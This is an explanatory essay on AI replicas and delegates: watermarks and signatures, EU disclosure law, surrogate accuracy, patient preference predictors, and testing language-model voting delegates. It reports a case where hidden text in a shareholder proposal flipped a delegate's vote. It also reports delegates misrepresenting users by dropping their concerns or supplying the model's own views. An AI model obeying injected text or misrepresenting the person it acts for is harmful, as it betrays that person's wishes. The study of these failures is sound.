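A watermark hides a statistical signal in the choice of words. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half a new way before each word, and makes the words in one half more likely. Ordinary text takes about 50% of its words from the favoured halves. If watermarked text takes 65%, a 200-word message will contain about 130 favoured words instead of 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 messages. Ten words are too few to test reliably, because even the strongest possible result, all ten favoured, would occur by chance in about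 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages and in only about 1% of watermarked ones.

A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's software produced the words, but it doesn't usually identify the person being imitated or show that they approved. Its absence proves little, because a fraudster can use an open-weight model without a watermark or reword the text. Watermarking also requires some freedom in word choice. If the replica has to write "but there we are" to sound like Maya, those words can't carry much of a signal, and changing them to strengthen it would damage her voice, so a builder should run the authorship test with the watermark on and off.

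A cryptographic signature uses a pair of keys. Maya keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Her software computes a signature from the private key and the exact text, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed that text and that nobody has changed it since. This works as well on ten words as on a thousand. But it doesn't show who wrote the text, since Maya can sign a draft by her replica, and anyone who steals her private key can sign anything. The replica should therefore have its own key, and Maya should sign a statement specifying what it may do and when her permission expires.

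The methods work best in combination:

| Who wrote and sent the message | Disclosure | Watermark | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maya** | None | None | Maya's key |
| **Her replica, properly set up** | Yes | Present, if the text is long enough | The replica's key, approved by Maya |
| **Maya, passing off the replica's draft as her own** | None | Present, if the text is long enough | Maya's key |
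| **A fraudster with an open-weight model** | None | None | None that matches |

Recipients can tell Maya from the fraudster only by her signature, and they can learn that a machine drafted her message only from the watermark. A missing signature is informative only if Maya signs everything and her correspondents check, which few people do with personal messages today. The arrangement lets a user keep a faithful voice, but it won't satisfy one who wants recipients to believe that she typed every word.

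### Disclosure duties in December 2026

The main general law is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Its duties have been directly applicable since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission (2026) states. Three of them matter for replicas that write:

- **Telling people that they are dealing with an AI.** Providers of systems meant to interact directly with people must make sure that those people know, unless it is obvious from the context.
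- **Marking output.** Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. There is an exception for help with standard editing and for systems that don't substantially alter what the user put in.
- **Labelling published text.** Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

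The amendment delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems on the market before 2 August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Those systems had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes. All three duties therefore now apply. An accompanying code of practice generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking, which makes sense because a single layer can easily fail.

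In July the Commission also approved draft guidelines on these duties, which will take effect after they are formally adopted in every EU language. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), they cover how AI agents should identify themselves. This matters for a replica that writes to strangers on somebody's behalf.

A chatbot that introduces itself as "AI Mark Sewards" would probably meet the first duty if it operated in the EU. The case of Maya's emails is less clear. If a model only tidies her draft, the editing exception may apply, and the labelling duty doesn't cover purely personal use. If the replica handles the correspondence by itself, its provider must make sure the people it writes to know they are dealing with an AI, however much it sounds like her.

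A narrower California rule from 2019 prohibits using an undisclosed bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It could apply to a candidate's replica that chats with voters, but not to a replica that writes Maya's thank-you letters.

Neither law requires proof that the person being imitated has authorised the replica; that is left to the law on consent. A fraudster's copy of Maya could disclose that it was an AI and carry a valid watermark, yet still have no right to speak for her.

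## How accurate a delegate must be before it acts for someone

When a patient can't communicate, doctors in most US states ask a surrogate, usually a spouse or another close relative, to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. A delegate, meaning a replica that speaks, negotiates or votes on a person's behalf, has much the same job. The accuracy of surrogates therefore shows how much error people already tolerate in a human stand-in.

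### How well relatives predict

Researchers usually test surrogates on hypothetical cases. The patient says whether they would want, for example, doctors to restart their heart after months in a coma, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy.

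Later work found a similar average but less consistent evidence about what improves it. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, report a median accuracy of 71% across the studies they reviewed. In one of these, with 300 patient-surrogate pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. Another, with 2,750 pairs, found no such benefit.

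Relatives also overestimate how well they know a person's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over who had partners. The participants identified their partner's wishes correctly between 35% and 81% of the time, depending on the question, although more than 80% of them thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well.

Even a high score may contain almost no knowledge of the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* put choices about stroke treatment to 200 pairs. These results come from its counts for two of the choices:

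| | Surrogates right | Right if everyone predicts the most popular choice | Patients with the less popular choice whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment** | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| **Clot-removal procedure or the drug** | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |

The study also reports kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

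For the first choice, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates picked the drug, so chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18, which is poor. A surrogate hardly needs to know a patient to predict that they want what most people want. That knowledge mattered for the 19 patients who wanted the procedure, and 17 of their surrogates got it wrong.

### Predicting a patient's wishes by machine

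A rule that uses no personal information can predict a patient's treatment choices as well as relatives can. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, based such a rule on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and refuses it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%.

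The philosopher Annette Rid and the bioethicist David Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor, which would refine such a rule with data on how preferences vary with traits such as age and religion. Critics objected that decisions about patients should rest on their own values, a concern that *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* repeats. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a design much closer to a replica, a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, which might include emails, health records and questionnaires.

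Nobody has published a test of the full design, but partial tests exist. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used conventional machine learning on survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether they would want resuscitation. Its best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three of its models were more accurate than the participants' partners. The gain over a trivial rule may be small, though. In Meier and colleagues' sample, from the same Swiss survey, predicting that everyone wanted resuscitation would have been right 63% of the time.

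Language models have reached similar scores from a handful of examples. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports about 70% for GPT-4. In an experiment that varied the number of sample answers, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train a GPT-4o agent on five resuscitation scenarios and found 86.7% agreement between the agent and its user. That is higher than the usual figure for relatives, but the two aren't comparable because the sample was tiny and the scenarios were different.

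Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient means understanding the reasons for their preferences, and that a fine-tuned model might default to the most common view in its original training data. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that a correct prediction is useful even without understanding. A model could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said they would never want to live unable to communicate, and the family could judge how much weight it deserved. Earp and colleagues think experiments should settle whether models default to common views. Starke and Jox evidently saw the value of experiments too, since they helped build the Swiss predictor.

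Earp and colleagues are probably too optimistic about existing evidence. They cite an interview study, evidently the one by Park and colleagues, as showing that replicas were about 85% accurate, close to people's own consistency. But that figure was normalised, and the replicas' raw accuracy was nearer 69%.

### Whether beating a relative is enough

In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that their predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Some critics replied that this ignored the costs of data security, regulation and training. Others said a predictor should clearly outperform relatives if it is used to overrule them or settle family disputes. Earp and colleagues now concede that a large gain in accuracy would be the strongest argument for the predictor. They maintain that a predictor only as accurate as surrogates could still help a patient who has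 no relatives, or relieve a daughter who feels the decision is hers alone.

Being more accurate than a relative is too low a standard if the relative is less accurate than simply guessing the most popular answer, as surrogates were in the stroke study. Accuracy is also only one reason to ask relatives. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they wouldn't use one, because they had decided based on the patient's best interests and hadn't tried to predict what the patient would choose.

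Relatives share some biases, including a tendency to choose more aggressive treatment than the patient wants, but each family also makes its own mistakes. A single predictor used in every hospital would repeat the same mistake for every similar patient.

A better standard is what would happen without the delegate. For an unconscious patient with no family, that might be a doctor's guess or a rule based on public preferences. For someone who would otherwise vote, it is their own vote, so the delegate has to match their choices almost as often as they would repeat those choices if asked twice. For someone who would otherwise stay at home, it is no vote. A delegate that was right 60% of the time would cast 60 votes that person wanted and 40 they didn't out of every 100, which would seem better than no vote unless thousands of delegates made their mistakes in the same direction.

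### Models in group decisions

Researchers who use models in group decisions disagree on what a delegate should get right. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a delegate by the group's outcome. They argue that requiring an exact copy of the person is too strict, because a delegate can word a point differently without affecting the decision. They consider matching each statement too lenient, because small errors can build up over a discussion. In their definition, a delegate represents someone well if the group reaches a result that its members would value as much as the one they would have reached themselves.

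Jarrett and colleagues used data from 2,290 people in Britain, who discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a mediating model drafted a statement meant to win general agreement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned models to write only the criticisms, based on each person's real opinion. They replaced either one member's criticism or everybody's, then used another model to predict how far each replaced member would agree with the revised statement. Predicted agreement fell little or not at all with fine-tuned delegates, but fell significantly with models that hadn't been fine-tuned.

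This measure can fail to detect a delegate that misrepresents the person it acts for. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that unusual criticisms tended to have little effect on the mediator's output, so replacing one person's criticism made little difference whichever model wrote it. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller fine-tuned model left out this worry and generated only agreement with the draft, including a claim that it captured the nuances. If the worry would not have changed the mediator's output, that delegate would still have scored perfectly. Jarrett and colleagues say that their delegates are for simulation and shouldn't replace accountable people, and that future work needs real people's approval of the results.

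Studies of voting also divide into those that check individual votes and those that check the collective result. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) has a model predict each survey respondent's vote from a profile that includes ideology, age and education, and counts how often the prediction matches the vote the person reported. Taking the majority of several predictions for each voter reduces random variation but doesn't remove consistent bias. *Generative AI voting* (2026) examines the collective result when models vote for people who abstain, and concludes that fair collective choice is resilient to the models' biases. This supports the choice of voting rule, but it doesn't show whether a model voted as the abstainer would have.

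*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gave a model short biographies of voters and had it vote yes or no on policy proposals, with instructions to act either as a delegate or as a trustee. The model's vote for the same voter sometimes changed with the instructions. Anyone who reports an accuracy figure therefore has to specify the model's role.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious trial so far, a public website where personal agents deliberate while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At set intervals, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes an opinion and ranks the proposed joint statements, and the site combines the rankings to pick a winner. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

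Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were to one another, but didn't ask users how often the opinions were right. Average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 when they had interviewed the user on the topic. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same four words. This evidence is indirect, because the users might really have agreed with one another, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still, 36 people would hardly have started with identical words, so the model most likely supplied its own view of the subject.

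In a smaller experiment, described in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist gave Claude Opus 4.5 an account of his views on how companies should be run, then showed it a shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human-rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting no and gave the reasons he would have given. He then added a message to the proposal, invisible to human readers, which claimed that large investors supported it and told the model to vote for it. The model changed its recommendation to yes. He has decided not to let the delegate vote unsupervised. A single proposal is little evidence of accuracy, but the experiment shows that people who write proposals can manipulate a delegate through the text it reads, even if nobody talks to it.

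| | What the model did | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| **Jarrett and colleagues** | Criticised a draft statement | The group's outcome, by predicted agreement |
| ***AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*** | Voted from a profile | The individual's reported vote |
| ***Generative AI voting*** | Voted for people who abstained | The group's outcome |
| **Low and colleagues** | Wrote opinions and ranked statements | Variety of opinions, and other models' ratings of the group's statement |
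| ***I Built Myself an AI Delegate*** | Recommended a vote | One individual's own judgement |

### How accurate delegates can reverse a vote

Suppose 1,000 people vote through delegates on a measure that 46% of them favour. The delegates vote against it for 10% of its supporters and for it for 25% of its opponents. They vote correctly for 414 of the 460 supporters and 405 of the 540 opponents, or 82% of people. But the measure gets 414 + 135 = 549 votes, so it passes with 55% even though most people oppose it.

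In general, if p is the true share of supporters, a is the error rate for supporters and b is the error rate for opponents:

reported support = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

Here are the same 1,000 people with other patterns of error:

| | Supporters reported as opponents | Opponents reported as supporters | Delegates right | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The example** | 46 | 135 | 82% | 55% |
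| **Errors that cancel** | 90 | 90 | 82% | 46% |
| **Same error rate on both sides** | 83 | 97 | 82% | 47% |
| **Only opponents misreported** | 0 | 41 | 96% | 50.1% |

When the errors cancel, the total is exactly right, even though 180 people had the wrong vote cast in their name. If the error rate is the same on both sides and below 50%, the errors narrow the margin but are not expected to reverse the result. In the last row, delegates that are right 96% of the time still reverse the result because all their errors favor the same side. Delegates with any average accuracy below 100% could reverse a close enough vote this way. Adding more voters doesn't help, because errors that favor one side shift the same share of the vote whether there are a thousand voters or a million.

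A language model's errors can favor some parties over others. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a language model recommend parties to German survey respondents. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, while an expert-designed model recommended it to 20%. Only 15% said they had voted for it. The language model hardly ever recommended two other parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Some respondents may have hidden a vote for the AfD, but that wouldn't explain the gap between the two models. A delegate with the same lean would have cast these votes instead of recommending them to voters, who could ignore the advice.

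If the organisers know both error rates, they can correct the total. In the example, the corrected support is (0.549 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.25) = 0.46. But they would have to estimate the rates for this particular measure by asking a sample of people how they would vote. About 400 people would be enough to estimate the net shift to within four percentage points, but a plain opinion poll of the same 400 would on its own estimate support to within five. The correction also doesn't show whose votes were wrong.

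### What a delegate's test should contain

A tester should score accuracy on each issue separately, since a delegate may be reliable on planning and unreliable on taxation. Each score needs a baseline from the same model with no personal data. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, the baseline votes came from asking the model for its own opinion of each proposal. The baseline matters because, in the mega-study, full personal data barely improved accuracy, and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports that its replicas predicted individual choices less than 60% of the time in one consumer experiment. A simple statistical model is worth trying too. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a transplant hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 was right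 82% of the time.

This part of the test takes the most time. If Maya answers 20 questions on an issue and her delegate gets 18 right, its true accuracy could be from about 70% to 97%. Ten issues would take 200 questions, and Maya would answer each one twice to measure her own consistency. At half a minute per answer, that takes three hours and 20 minutes.

Measuring **the direction of errors** requires data from many people, so whoever runs the vote should be responsible for it. The organisers should publish the two error rates for each measure instead of a single accuracy figure. One person's delegate can also be biased, for example towards the model's own opinions, and Maya's 200 answers would give some indication of that without her having to answer more questions.

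**Unusual views** need a separate score, because they are where a person most needs a delegate. The tester picks out the questions on which Maya disagrees with the no-data baseline. Suppose there are 40 of these among her 200, and the delegate gets 12 of them right, along with 144 of the other 160. Its overall score is 78%, below the baseline's 80%, because it gained 12 answers on her unusual views and lost 16 on her ordinary ones. The tester needs the scores for both groups of questions, since a delegate that contradicted the baseline at random would also get some unusual views right. This adds little work if the 200 questions include enough disagreements, but someone with conventional opinions may have to answer many more to produce 40.

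A delegate also needs **a rule for abstaining and asking**. If asking the person always gives the right answer, the delegate should act alone only when

probability of being right > 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a wrong vote)

Suppose answering takes Maya 15 minutes, and she would give up two and a half hours to prevent a wrong vote on the flats. The delegate should then vote without her only if it is more than 90% sure. On a minor matter, where she would give up only an hour, 75% is enough. The accuracy a delegate needs therefore depends on how bad a mistake in that decision would be for the person.

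The rule works only if the delegate's stated confidence is accurate. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes delegates for shareholders, cites some encouraging evidence from a 2023 study, in which models that had seen a person's earlier votes gave well-calibrated predictions of new ones. It is riskier to let an agent decide from a general impression whether it knows enough to act. Habermolt's agents joined only discussions for which they judged their notes sufficient, and still produced the 36 identical openings. Nearly all the agents in that discussion had profiles that Low and colleagues counted as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

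Abstaining without asking can distort a vote. If delegates in the example always voted correctly when they voted, but abstained for 5% of supporters and 25% of opponents, they would cast 437 votes for the measure and 405 against, and it would pass with 52%. A tester should report how often a delegate abstains on each side and how often its votes are right.

A delegate needs re-testing because people change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients made unpredictable changes to their end-of-life preferences. A re-test every few months could use 20 of the 200 questions, chosen afresh each time, since repeating them all would be excessive. It would take ten minutes and catch a large change, though not a small one. A full test makes sense after a serious illness or a new job, or when the builder switches to a new model. A delegate that negotiates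 also needs a test of whether its positions drift under pressure, and one that reads other people's proposals needs a test with misleading text added to them.

Finally, the person needs **a record they can inspect and revoke**. It should list each question, the delegate's answer, its confidence and the material it relied on. The person should see this record before the vote becomes final. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* criticises digital twins for giving people no further say in how the twin represents them. Sim and colleagues' participants also wanted human approval and a way to cut the agent off.

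But people may not use the record. Habermolt let users edit everything, and emailed them each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of its 91 users with an opinion on the site ever revised one. When users corrected their agent's notes, the correction affected only future opinions, and earlier ones based on the same mistake stayed in place. Low and colleagues suggest dividing the notes into separate items, each linked to the opinions it influenced, so that users could find all the affected opinions after a correction. In an election, such a record would also let an employer or a violent husband demand to see how someone voted, which a secret ballot prevents.

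### Whether checking defeats the purpose

People who want delegates can reasonably object that having to check every vote defeats the purpose, since anyone with time to do that could vote themselves. A busy person may also prefer a mediocre delegate to having no voice at all.

The strength of the objection depends on the number of decisions. Suppose Maya faces 100 proposals a year, and deciding them all herself would take 25 hours, at 15 minutes each. Her delegate refers 20 of them to her, which takes five hours, and she checks ten of the rest at random, which takes two and a half. With the initial test, the first year takes her just under 11 hours, less than half the time. If the delegate is wrong on 20% of the votes it casts alone, ten random checks have an 89% chance of catching at least one mistake. If it is wrong on 5%, there are fewer mistakes to catch, and the chance falls to 40%.

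The objection holds when there are few decisions. California's ballot in November 2024 had ten statewide propositions, which would take Maya two and a half hours at the same rate, less than the initial test alone. She would do better to use the model as an adviser and vote herself. A patient may face only one decision, with nobody to ask when it comes. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that would allow earlier checking, in which the model drafts the patient's advance directive and the patient corrects and approves it while still able to.

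Saving time may not be the only thing that matters. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book that takes the idea of political proxies seriously, warns against letting AI erode people's democratic instincts. Low and colleagues similarly argue that deliberation should change people's minds as well as count their opinions, and can't easily do so if only their agents attend. On this view, a delegate's occasional question is useful to Maya even when its guess would have been right, because she has to work out what she thinks.
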